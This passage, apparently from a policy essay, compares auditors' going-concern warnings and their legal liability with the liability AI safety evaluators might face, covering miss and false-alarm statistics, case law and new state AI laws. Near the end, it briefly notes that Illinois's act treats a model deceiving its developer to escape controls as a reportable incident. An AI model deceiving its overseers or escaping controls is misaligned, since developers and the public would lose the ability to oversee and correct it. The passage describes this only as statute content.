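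British auditors caught 25% of failures and American auditors 60%, but much of that gap may come from which companies the researchers counted. Only 40% of the British companies had reported a loss in their last accounts, and about a quarter had negative net assets, meaning that they owed more than they owned. Many therefore did not look distressed on paper. Of the 39 companies with both a loss and negative net assets, auditors had warned about 20, or 51%, which is close to the 57% of bankruptcies that auditors caught in Blay and colleagues' distressed sample.

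The meaning of "liquidation" may also explain some of the gap. British law lets a solvent company liquidate voluntarily, for instance when its owners no longer need it, and Brackley and colleagues don't say they excluded such cases. A company's last accounts may also be old by the time it collapses. Bosman found that only 12% of bankrupt Dutch companies had filed timely audited accounts, or a valid exemption, in the year before bankruptcy.

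These objections don't excuse the auditors of the other 19 companies with both a loss and negative net assets. Those auditors had enough evidence to ask hard questions, but gave no warning. A few may have had good reasons, such as a parent company's promise of support, but it would be surprising if all 19 did.

The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) responded that audit quality has improved since the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018. It cited inspections in which the Financial Reporting Council, the British audit regulator, found a rising share of good audits. ICAEW also complained that the researchers had ignored the part company directors play in collapses and the government's decision to drop planned reforms.

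None of this contradicts the count of missing warnings. The inspections measure how well auditors did their work, and an auditor can follow every procedure and still miss a failure. The researchers' total also combines the years 2010 to 2022, so it can't show whether auditors improved after 2018. Adam Leaver, one of the researchers, called the recent changes welcome but was unsure whether they went far enough.

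ICAEW's point about directors is harder to settle. Brackley and colleagues say that a lack of information could rarely explain a missing warning, because auditors complained of insufficient evidence in only 8 of the 250 audits. Their argument covers directors who openly withhold documents, but not those who give the auditor convincing false ones, since a deceived auditor has no reason to complain.

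Brackley and colleagues also can't measure how often British auditors raised false alarms, because their sample includes only companies that failed. Without knowing whether auditors issued warnings about 2% of surviving companies or 20%, they can't calculate a likelihood ratio.

Bloomberg Law's *Nearly Half of 2023's Biggest Bankruptcies Lacked Key Warnings* (2024) found that nearly half of the 20 largest American public companies that filed for bankruptcy in 2023 had no warning from managers or auditors. They included the drugstore chain Rite Aid and the retailer Party City. Their financial statements disclosed money troubles but did not state substantial doubt that the companies would survive another year. Twenty companies are too few to show a trend, but the share is close to the 40% that auditors missed in the decade from 2000.

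| Study | Companies | Failure counted | Failures without a warning | Warned companies that did not fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carson and colleagues | US public, 2000–2010 | Bankruptcy within a year | 39.9% | 98.3% |
| Blay and colleagues | US distressed, smaller auditors, 2001–2011 | Bankruptcy within a year of the opinion | 43.4% | 93.0% |
| *Auditor Expertise and Bank Failure* | US public banks, 2002–2023 | Bank failure within a year | 89.7% | 65.2% |
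| Brackley and colleagues | 250 large UK companies, 2010–2022 | Liquidation after the last accounts | About 75% | Not measured |
| Hardies and colleagues | Belgian distressed private, 2008–2013 | Any end to the company within a year of the accounts | 69.3% | Not measured |
| Bosman | Dutch companies with required audits, 2012–2020 | Bankruptcy within a year of the accounts | 39 cases | Over 99% |

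In the Dutch row, a bankruptcy counted as a miss only if an auditor had given a clean opinion on recent accounts. Most of the 572 bankrupt companies Bosman found had filed no such accounts in time, so the auditors' miss rate is not 39 out of 572, or 7%.

### Which auditors do better

In the British data, the auditors with the weakest clients warned most often. KPMG had warned 38% of its failed clients and Deloitte 36%, against 23% for PwC and 20% for EY. Of KPMG's failed clients, 23% had both a loss and negative net assets, compared with 8% of EY's, so Brackley and colleagues advise caution about the ranking. Auditors outside the four biggest firms warned the smallest share, 17%, which the researchers cite as a reason for caution about expecting more competition to improve audits.

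Hardies and colleagues cite studies of listed companies in which the biggest audit firms made fewer mistakes of both kinds. In their own Belgian sample of private companies, the four biggest firms missed 71.8% of failures and the others 64.9%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the clients' condition. Industry specialists and experienced auditors did no better than other auditors. Hardies and colleagues suggest that auditors of private companies have less reason to be accurate, since they face few lawsuits and little damage to their reputation.

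Expertise seems to help when auditing banks. In *Auditor Expertise and Bank Failure*, auditors who specialised in banking within their state missed fewer failures and raised fewer false alarms. Larger audit firms also missed fewer failures, but raised no fewer false alarms. These comparisons rest on very few cases, because the whole sample had only about 16 correct warnings.

A state specialist may know the local economy and the bank's borrowers, which would improve the test itself. Or the specialists may simply have easier clients, even though the study controls for the banks' condition.

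### Auditors against statistical models

Some early studies reported that statistical models predicted company failures better than auditors did. This was surprising because auditors see contracts, board minutes and the managers' own forecasts, while a model usually uses only published numbers, such as debts and profits.

Those studies often used matched samples, with equal numbers of bankrupt and sound companies. Suppose a model catches 85% of bankruptcies and wrongly flags 5% of sound companies. In a matched sample, 94% of the companies it flags will go bankrupt. Among the 88,359 company-years in the data of Carson and colleagues, it would flag about 4,700, and 337 of those flags, or 7%, would be correct. That is still better than the auditors' 1.7%.

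Hopwood, McKeown and Mutchler made this kind of correction in 1994. They separated companies already under financial stress from the rest, and allowed for how rare bankruptcy is and for the unequal costs of the two mistakes. They concluded that neither auditors nor the model predicted bankruptcy very well, so the model had seemed better largely because of how earlier researchers compared the two.

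In a more recent study, *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?*, Gutiérrez Caro (2020) used American data from 1996 to 2015 and found that auditors' warnings alone predicted defaults about as well as a model built on financial ratios. This is a little disappointing, because auditors have access to everything in the model and much more.

But the warnings and the model did not flag all the same companies. When Gutiérrez Caro added the warnings to a model that already used financial ratios and stock-market data, the number of defaults it predicted rose by 4.4%. So auditors add a little information that investors can't get from public numbers. Auditors also make a yes-or-no decision, so a company that just crosses their threshold gets the same warning as one that will run out of money next month, whereas a model can give the two different probabilities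 of default.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to auditors because a model's designers can choose the cut-off that best predicts default, while an auditor has to apply the professional standard for substantial doubt and think about lawsuits and fees. An auditor may know that a company is in danger and still not issue a warning. A low score could therefore mean either that the auditor missed the problem or that the auditor saw it and kept quiet.

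### When extra warnings catch nothing extra

Blay and colleagues found more false alarms and no fewer misses when they compared American states, and the counts behind that comparison show how far the finding can be trusted. For each year, they ranked states by how often auditors there had given distressed companies a first-time warning the year before, and divided the states into four groups. They then measured the accuracy of the smaller audit firms in each group.

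| | States with the fewest earlier warnings | States with the most earlier warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 1,129 | 2,202 |
| First-time warnings | 110 (9.7%) | 306 (13.9%) |
| Bankruptcies within a year | 20 | 28 |
| Bankruptcies with a warning | 10 (50%) | 14 (50%) |
| Warned companies that did not go bankrupt | 90.9% | 95.4% |
| False-alarm rate | 9.0% | 13.4% |

In both groups of states, auditors warned of exactly half of the bankruptcies. Blay and colleagues measure false alarms as a share of all warnings, and that share was 95.4% in the states with more warnings, against 90.9% in the others. Part of the gap arises because bankruptcies were rarer in the states with more warnings (1.3% of reports, against 1.8%). The share of surviving companies that received a warning, calculated from the same counts, doesn't depend on how rare bankruptcies are, and it was also higher in those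 states, at 13.4% against 9.0%. Companies that went bankrupt were 3.7 times as likely to have received a warning as companies that survived (the likelihood ratio), against 5.5 times in the other states.

The result for misses is based on 48 bankruptcies, too few to rule out that auditors in the high-warning states were somewhat better at catching failures. The rise in false alarms is only marginally significant in the full sample, with an 8% chance of a difference this large if there were no real effect. It is much clearer among companies with stock-market data, where the share of warned companies that avoided bankruptcy rose from 78.3% to 95.5%, although the lower figure comes from only 23 warnings.

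Blay and colleagues also tracked changes within states. When auditors in a state gave more warnings one year, a larger share of the next year's warnings proved false, even after allowing for changes in the local economy. Misses also rose, although extra caution should reduce them. But that result comes from only 31 state-year pairs, and Blay and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

The pattern did not appear among the four biggest audit firms, whose staff train together nationally and hear less local talk. Blay and colleagues found no significant link between earlier and later warnings after 2007 either, though several well-established causes of warnings also stopped being significant in that smaller sample. The evidence is weak that local habits made auditors miss more failures, but stronger that the additional warnings were mostly false alarms.

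## How the threat of lawsuits changes auditors' warnings

A bankrupt company can rarely repay its investors and lenders, but its auditor usually still has money and insurance, so they look for grounds to sue the auditor too. What they must prove depends on who they are and where they sue. Legislators and judges have changed these rules several times, so researchers can check whether auditors warn less often when a lawsuit becomes less likely.

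### Who can sue an auditor

American investors usually sue auditors in federal court under Rule 10b-5, which prohibits securities fraud. As *Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives* explains, they have to show that the auditor intended to deceive, so a careless audit is not enough. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers shares sold in a public offering, is tougher on auditors. If the accounts in the offering documents are wrong, buyers do not have to prove intent, and the auditor must show that it took reasonable care.

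Lenders who want to sue over a careless audit have to rely on common law, which judges develop case by case. The leading American example is Cardozo's opinion in *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (1931). In early 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. audited Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, and gave it 32 numbered copies of the certified balance sheet, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent. An employee had recorded about $707,000 of invented sales, and the auditors had not checked them. Ultramares, a finance company, lent money after seeing one of the copies, and Stern went bankrupt in January 1925.

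A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for negligence. New York's highest court overturned the award, though it agreed that the evidence supported a finding of negligence. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that one careless mistake could otherwise make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The same fear applies to an AI evaluator whose reports anyone can download. The court ordered a new trial on the separate claim of fraud.

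Britain's House of Lords set a similar limit on auditors' duties in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity plc, and then taken it over, after Fidelity reported a profit of £1.3 million. Caparo sued the auditors, alleging that Fidelity had really lost over £400,000. The judges held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, because an auditor's duty is to the shareholders as a group and does not cover one investor's decision to buy more shares.

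A British auditor can still take on a duty to an outsider by dealing with them. Most auditors now add a disclaimer to their reports, but Healey and Smith (2026), in *Auditors face liability risk in longer going concern reviews*, point to a 2023 decision that a disclaimer does not always protect them. In Britain, a going concern review must cover at least 12 months from the date when directors approve the accounts, and clients increasingly ask for 15 months or more, sometimes because a lender wants reassurance. An auditor who agrees, knowing that the lender will rely on the review, may owe the lender a duty as well.

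### Why a missed bankruptcy leads to lawsuits

None of these laws makes an auditor liable just because a client failed. But when a client goes bankrupt, investors have losses to recover and a reason to re-examine the audit. By then everyone knows which warning signs mattered and which rescue plans failed, so a close decision can look like an obvious mistake.

Portland State University's *New Study Highlights Practical Implications of ASC 205-40 for Auditors* describes the case of the retailer Sears. Its managers disclosed substantial doubt about the company's survival, but its auditor, Deloitte, issued a standard opinion without a warning. Sears then filed for bankruptcy. Managers and auditors work under different rules, so both may have followed theirs, but this is hard to explain to a jury.

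University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020) describes research that found audit firms face more lawsuits when the PCAOB's public inspection reports show deficiencies in their work. A client's bankruptcy creates an opportunity to sue, and reported deficiencies in the firm's other audits make the case look stronger to lawyers.

*2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the U.S. Securities Laws* (Applefeld and Jensen, 2026) describes a report by members of a US Senate subcommittee on KPMG's audits of three banks that collapsed in 2023, including Silicon Valley Bank. The investigators spent 28 months on the report and reviewed more than 400,000 pages, knowing from the start that the banks had failed. Their criticism of KPMG may not rest only on hindsight, since they concluded that KPMG had known about problems for years. Applefeld and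 Jensen work at a law firm that sues on behalf of investors, so they have no reason to be gentle with auditors.

They also report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US financial markets, has become less of a threat to auditors. It brought 17 actions against auditors in 2023, seven in 2024, and none against audit firms in 2025. The PCAOB's total fell less sharply, from 53 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

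### The 1995 limits on lawsuits

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder for groups of investors to sue American auditors and reduced what many auditors would have to pay if they lost. ICAEW's *Auditors liability conundrum* illustrates the older rule, joint and several liability, with an invented fraud case. A court finds a dishonest employee 80% responsible, a software company 10% and the auditors 10%. The employee has few assets and the software company has closed, so the auditors pay all the damages.

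Under the 1995 act, an auditor that had not knowingly broken the law would generally pay only for its own share of the blame. With a 10% share of $20 million in damages, the auditor would pay $2 million, which would raise the warning threshold in the earlier lawsuit example from 50% to 91%.

Geiger (2001), in *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation*, summarises a study with K. Raghunandan of 383 listed companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998. After the 1995 act, auditors were less likely to have warned about a company before it went bankrupt. The drop remained after Geiger and Raghunandan controlled for the companies' size and financial condition, and for delays in the audit report and the bankruptcy filing.

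Most of the change came from companies with milder signs of trouble. This is consistent with auditors using a higher threshold for warnings, since they would probably warn about a company close to collapse under either set of rules. The act also wrote the auditor's duty to evaluate a client's survival into federal law, which should, if anything, have led to more warnings.

But other things also changed in those years. The recession of the early 1990s gave way to a long boom, which may have made troubled companies' recovery plans more believable. Audit firms were also earning more from consulting for their clients, so they had more to lose by upsetting them. And in 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that private investors could not sue someone merely for helping another party commit securities fraud. That ruling also reduced auditors' legal risk, so it supports the general argument about lawsuits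 but makes the effect of the 1995 act harder to isolate.

Geiger and Raghunandan (2002), in *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment*, examined 1,871 companies under financial stress, whether or not they later failed. Auditors were less likely to issue going-concern warnings in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and less likely again in 1999–2000. A law passed in 1995 explains the first drop better than the second, unless auditors needed several years to learn how much the law had reduced their risk of being sued. The two drops look as much like a trend as a response to that law.

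*Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2006) provides better evidence for the lawsuit explanation. It covers 694 financially stressed companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 2001. Warnings fell most sharply at the six biggest audit firms, which were the most attractive targets for lawsuits. A stronger economy doesn't easily explain this difference, since it should have affected smaller auditors too. The growth of consulting is harder to rule out, since the biggest firms did the most of it.

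### Warnings after Enron

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed the following year. Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2005), in *Recent Changes in the Association between Bankruptcies and Prior Audit Opinions*, studied 226 financially stressed companies that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. Auditors were more likely to give a warning after December 2001 than before.

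The US economy was coming out of a recession at the time, so Geiger and colleagues also looked at 93 companies that went bankrupt in 1991 and 1992, during an earlier recovery. Auditors warned less often then than in 2002–03. Differences between the companies did not fully explain the rise after Enron either.

Congress had left the 1995 limits on lawsuits in place, so looser rules on suing cannot explain the rise. In July 2002 it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB and required more extensive audit work. Newspapers and politicians were watching auditors closely, and Andersen's partners had just lost their firm. Any of these could have made auditors more worried about failing to warn, and the new audit work could also have helped them spot trouble.

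Feldmann and Read (2010) examined 565 bankruptcies from 2000 to 2008 and found that the share preceded by a going-concern warning rose sharply in 2002–03, then declined and eventually returned to its level before Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act was still in force and the PCAOB was still inspecting audit firms when the share fell, so public attention probably accounted for much of the rise.

Auditors' warnings rose and fell in a similar way a few years later. *The Global Financial Crisis*, a study of stressed companies that went bankrupt between 2004 and 2010, found that auditors were more likely to have warned after the crisis began. Rickling and colleagues studied 305 bankruptcies from 2008 to 2014 and found more warnings during the crisis and fewer after it. But a crisis also makes companies more likely to fail, so some of the additional warnings may have been good judgement about a bad economy.

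### Whether a warning protects the auditor

If auditors issue warnings because they fear lawsuits, a warning should make a lawsuit less likely or less expensive. This is hard to check because auditors are most likely to warn about the companies that are most likely to get them sued. The invented numbers below describe 2,000 companies. In each group, a warning halves the auditor's risk of a lawsuit.

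| | Warned | Lawsuits against the auditor | Not warned | Lawsuits against the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe trouble | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Mild trouble | 100 | 1 (1%) | 900 | 18 (2%) |
| All companies | 900 | 81 (9%) | 1,100 | 58 (5%) |

Warnings appear to attract lawsuits in the bottom row only because it combines companies in different condition. Separating the companies by condition solves the problem here, but real auditors know things about their clients that don't appear in any database. They may also warn because they expect a lawsuit.

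Kaplan and Williams (2013), in *Do going concern audit reports protect auditors from litigation?*, estimated two equations together, one predicting whether the auditor warns, based partly on the risk of a lawsuit, and the other predicting whether investors sue the auditor, based partly on whether it warned. To separate the two effects, this kind of method needs facts that influence one decision without directly influencing the other, and its results are unreliable if those facts are poorly chosen.

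The researchers found that higher legal risk led auditors to warn more often, and that warnings made investors less likely to sue the auditors. The W. P. Carey School of Business, where Kaplan was a professor, reports that the researchers began with 1,211 companies in securities class actions between 1986 and 2009 and narrowed them down to 147 that were financially stressed and had a major auditor. Auditors had warned in about a third of these cases.

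The researchers could find the outcomes of 127 lawsuits. A warning made a settlement above $2 million less likely, but its effect on dismissals and smaller settlements was unclear. Only about 40 of the 127 cases involved a warning, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on either. Kaplan suggests that some of the smaller settlements ended nuisance cases that would have cost more to fight.

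A warning could protect the auditor against lawsuits in at least two ways. An investor who bought shares after reading it will struggle to argue that the auditor hid the danger. The share price may also fall when the warning appears, which leaves investors with less to lose when the company fails. Neither effect depends on how good the auditor's reasons were, so an auditor with little evidence may gain as much protection as one who investigated thoroughly.

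### Unlimited liability in China and Britain

Partners in an audit firm with unlimited liability can lose their own savings and homes if the firm can't pay its debts, while the owners of a limited-liability company risk only what they have put into it. In *Auditors' organizational form, legal liability, and reporting conservatism*, Firth, Mo and Wong (2011) compared the two kinds of firm using 5,007 audits of Chinese listed companies from 2000 to 2004.

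Firth and colleagues found that audit partnerships with unlimited liability were more likely than limited-liability audit firms to issue something other than a clean opinion. The difference came from going-concern opinions on distressed companies, with no statistical evidence of a difference for other companies. Cautious auditors may choose to work in partnerships, which would produce the same pattern even if liability had no effect. But auditors also issued fewer such opinions after turning their firms into limited-liability companies, which makes that explanation less convincing.

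China, by contrast, later increased auditors' liability. From 2010 it required all audit firms to become limited liability partnerships, which, despite the name, removed the cap on what a negligent auditor could lose. He, Pan and Tian (2017), in *Legal Liability, Government Intervention, and Auditor Behaviour*, found that auditors then issued more going-concern opinions and charged higher fees. The change was compulsory, so the result can't come from cautious auditors choosing the stricter form.

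Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, studied British firms that switched from unlimited liability to limited liability partnerships. They found no evidence that audit quality fell afterwards, but the firms' client base shifted towards riskier listed companies.

The two countries' reforms had the same name but made nearly opposite changes. In China, the reform increased what a negligent auditor could lose. In Britain, it mainly protected partners from paying for a colleague's mistakes. The firm's own assets remained at risk, and a partner who had been personally negligent might still be liable, so the person deciding whether to warn had less reason to behave differently.

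British firms also chose whether and when to switch, and Lennox and Li found that larger firms and those with more legal risk were more likely to do so. A firm that switches because it expects more lawsuits may stay careful for the same reason, which would hide some of the effect of its new protection. Firms could also respond to lower personal risk by taking on riskier clients, without necessarily changing how they treat any given client.

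British auditors may have had stronger reasons to be careful besides protecting the partners' personal wealth. He and colleagues argue that liability can shape auditors' behaviour in emerging markets, where other checks are relatively weak. Together, the studies suggest that liability has the most effect when it falls on the person making the decision and that person has few other reasons to be careful.

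### Differences between American states and courts

*State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) compared states by how easily outsiders can sue a negligent auditor and how courts divide the damages. Auditors were more likely to issue going-concern warnings about distressed clients from states with tougher liability rules.

California sharply restricted auditors' liability to outsiders in 1992, and New Jersey did the same in 1995. Warnings to companies in those states then fell relative to warnings elsewhere. This is stronger evidence than comparing national warnings from before and after 1995, because the other states went through the same economic boom and change in federal law.

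*Federal Judge Ideology* compares federal appeals courts instead. Earlier research found that investors sue more often and win larger settlements where Democratic presidents have appointed more of the judges. The study measures a court's ideology by the chance that a randomly chosen panel of three judges has a majority of Democratic appointees. If four of a court's ten judges are Democratic appointees, that chance is one in three.

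The sample contains 17,073 yearly observations of financially distressed companies from 2001 to 2014. Among auditors outside the four biggest firms, a one-standard-deviation increase in that chance (18 percentage points) was associated with a rise of about 0.9 percentage points in the probability of a first-time warning, which averaged 10%. The link remained when the researchers compared each company with itself over time, so it isn't simply due to different courts covering different kinds of companies.

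The four biggest firms did not warn significantly more often in the riskier courts, but they charged higher fees there, which suggests they had noticed the risk. Yet Geiger and colleagues had found that the biggest firms reacted most to the 1995 act.

One possible explanation is that investors try to sue the biggest firms everywhere, because those firms have the most money. If a lawsuit is already likely, a slightly friendlier court makes little difference, and under the threshold formula each further increase in legal risk lowers the threshold by less than the last. The 1995 act was a much larger change that reduced both the chance of a lawsuit and the size of possible judgments.

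### More accurate or only readier to warn

The studies of bankrupt companies before and after 1995 and Enron leave out companies that survived, so they can't show whether false alarms also changed. *Federal Judge Ideology* measures both false alarms and misses. Among smaller audit firms, false alarms rose with legal risk, but misses did not fall significantly. This resembles the pattern Blay and colleagues found among auditors who followed their neighbours, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

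Over 90% of warnings in comparable American samples are false alarms, so almost any increase in warnings will also appear as an increase in false alarms. A drop in missed failures would be very hard to detect because it would be so small. The smaller firms account for roughly 6,700 of the company-years, so a rise of 0.9 percentage points in their warning rate would mean about 59 more warnings. If 7% of these came true, as in Blay and colleagues' sample, auditors would have caught about four more failures.

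Other evidence suggests that auditors can improve when the rules get tougher. Foster and Ward found that American auditors' opinions improved statistical predictions of bankruptcy more after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act than before it. They connect this to the more extensive audit work the act required, which is different from a greater fear of lawsuits.

In China, He and colleagues found that after the 2010 reform, auditors not only warned more often but also did more to restrain their clients' manipulation of earnings. *Audit firm legal form and fraudulent financial reporting* (2010) reports that fraud was more likely among clients of Chinese audit firms with limited liability. That result is less convincing than the one about the compulsory reform, because dishonest companies may have deliberately picked those auditors.

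Liability has clearly made auditors more willing to warn in several settings, but the evidence that it has made them more accurate is weaker. It probably improves accuracy only when auditors respond by investigating more. An auditor who fears a lawsuit can ask for more documents and refuse to sign a clean opinion without them. An AI evaluator usually needs the developer's permission to run more tests, so a greater fear of lawsuits could make it warn more often on the same evidence.

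## What AI evaluators can be held liable for

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no reported case of anyone suing an AI evaluator over its findings, whether for missing a dangerous capability or for announcing one. Brundage and colleagues say only that an evaluator could fear a lawsuit from a developer over honest results that hurt its products or share price. Evaluators lack the century of judgments that auditors have about their own profession, so their lawyers have to work from cases about other kinds of inspector, contracts that outsiders rarely see, and a few new statutes that place almost all their duties on developers.

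### Lawsuits over a missed capability

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gives no serious help with making biological weapons. The developer releases the model, and somebody uses it to make such a weapon. The weapon injures people, and investors, business customers and insurers lose money. Courts would treat the injuries and the financial losses differently.

Those who lost only money would face the limits that *Ultramares* and *Caparo* set on auditors' duties, though the evaluator would be more exposed to liability if it knew that a particular insurer or customer was waiting for the report before signing a deal. The evaluator could also face a claim under Section 11 of the Securities Act if the developer sold shares to the public and the offering documents named the evaluator, with its consent, as the source of a report. Section 11 covers engineers and other experts as well as accountants.

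Injured people have a better chance of holding an evaluator liable. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American common law, anyone who carelessly performs a safety service for a client can be liable for physical harm to outsiders if the carelessness increased the danger, if they had taken over a duty that the client owed to the outsiders, or if the client or the victims relied on the work. A victim who had never heard of the evaluator could therefore argue that the developer relied on the evaluator's report when releasing the model.

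Courts have accepted similar claims against people who only vouched for a product. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California appeals court allowed a woman to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), England's Court of Appeal decided that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt when it crashed.

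Even if the evaluator owed a duty of care, the victim would have to prove that a careful evaluator would have found the capability and that a warning would have changed what happened, which could be difficult. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day it declared the model Critical, so an evaluator could argue that a warning would not have kept a dangerous model off the market. The victim could reply that Astra came with stronger protections, and that a warning would have led to them here too. The evaluator would also blame the criminal who misused the model.

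It is also unclear what counts as a careful evaluation. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which can be stricter than what is common. It gives the example of a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many tugboats had none, but the court compared the price of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo and found the owner at fault. The paper is about developers, but if courts applied the same reasoning to evaluators, an evaluator could not defend a weak test merely by showing that its competitors used it too. It would have a better defence if the developer had refused to permit a stronger test, at least if the report disclosed the refusal.

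An evaluator can partly protect itself by contract. Brundage and colleagues say developers typically give evaluators access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, so it is hard to know what protection evaluators usually get. A contract can limit what the developer may claim from the evaluator, or make the developer pay if somebody else sues, but it cannot take away the rights of a victim who never signed it. A disclaimer in the report is similarly limited, because it works best against people who claim to have read and relied on the report. British law also prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence.

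The evaluator can also write a narrower report. Auditors are not allowed to use conditional wording in a going-concern paragraph, but an AI evaluator can write that it found no evidence of a capability in five days of testing a particular version of the model. That statement may be honest and is hard to attack in court, but readers learn little from it about whether the model is dangerous. Fear of lawsuits could therefore lead evaluators to word their reports more carefully instead of issuing more warnings.

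### Lawsuits over a warning

After an evaluator issues a warning, the developer is the likely plaintiff because it knows who the evaluator is, probably has a contract with them, and can afford to sue.

The simplest claim would be breach of confidentiality. The developer would have to show only that the evaluator disclosed something it had promised to keep secret, not that the warning was wrong. This risk therefore adds as much to C_true, the cost of a correct warning, as to C_false in the formula for the warning threshold.

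An evaluator could also face trade-secret claims, because it may need to describe unpublished training methods or safeguards to explain why it is worried. A correct explanation may reveal more than a mistaken one. American federal law protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only for reporting or investigating a suspected violation of the law. An evaluator could not count on this protection, since a model can have a dangerous capability even if its developer has broken no law.

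Computer-access laws are a bigger problem for researchers who test a model through an ordinary account than for evaluators who have the developer's permission. A researcher checking whether a model will help with a weapon has to ask for that help, which the terms of service usually forbid. Brundage and colleagues say such terms can make researchers afraid of losing their accounts or facing legal action. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said existing law covers security testing of software but should explicitly cover research into other AI risks, such as discrimination and harmful outputs.

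A claim for disparagement looks weaker. Under American law, the developer would generally have to prove that the warning was false, that the evaluator knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that the warning caused a specific financial loss. It would be very hard to prove that an evaluator was lying when it wrote that it "cannot rule out" a capability. But even a hopeless lawsuit costs money to defend, which would strain a small nonprofit much more than a large developer.

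### State laws and the Illinois audit

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A briefing from the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, calls this a self-described policy commitment rather than an audit mandate. New York's legislature initially passed an audit requirement, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that it was removed during months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry.

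Neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53 imposes duties on evaluators, so an evaluator is unlikely to violate either law. The RAISE Act also expressly rules out private lawsuits under its provisions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. SB 53 doesn't expressly rule them out, but only California's attorney general can seek its civil penalties.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. From 2028, every developer of the most advanced models with yearly revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of such models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment cannot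 depend on the result. It is unclear whether a separate consulting contract would count as a financial interest, which could matter if large consulting firms take up this work.

The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of its published safety documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, restrict note-taking and impose confidentiality terms. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on safety frameworks, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

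This audit checks compliance, so a developer with a dangerous model could pass it. The act requires developers to write their own frameworks, including capability thresholds and ways of assessing them. If a developer promises weak tests and runs them properly, the auditor may have no deviation to report.

But the same section forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. An auditor who believes a developer has wrongly denied a dangerous capability might have to report that denial as a breach. The developer would have a defence if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. An overoptimistic reading of ambiguous test results would often meet that standard, so the rule gives auditors only limited scope to warn about capabilities.

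The act penalizes developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. It sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work. The act creates no private right to sue over violations, but it leaves existing legal duties and remedies in place, so an injured person could still sue the auditor for negligence.

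The act could make such a claim easier to argue. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which gives a court a benchmark for their work, although AI evaluation has few such standards yet. The developer must also keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to see it. A victim's lawyer could still ask a court to order its release and, if the court agreed, would read it knowing what the auditor had missed.

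The act does little to help auditors warn the state directly. It gives the public a way to report critical safety incidents, but most kinds of incident require actual harm. One kind covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. A capability discovered in testing would therefore rarely qualify. The whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, which probably means the developer's staff and not the auditor's.

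Other states are considering related rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that Virginia's legislature dropped a plan to license evaluators and ordered a study instead. A proposal before the Massachusetts senate would require developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

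### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to requiring an outside test of capabilities. Developers can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none.

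For models already on the market, signatories also agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access. They promise not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must meet conditions such as following the developer's disclosure procedure and not deliberately disrupting the model's availability. This promise reduces the legal risk of publishing a warning, whether or not the warning proves right.

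The code does not settle what happens when an evaluator misses a dangerous capability. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for damage involving AI, but Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned it in early 2025. An injured European would mostly have to rely on national law to sue an evaluator.

### The federal bills

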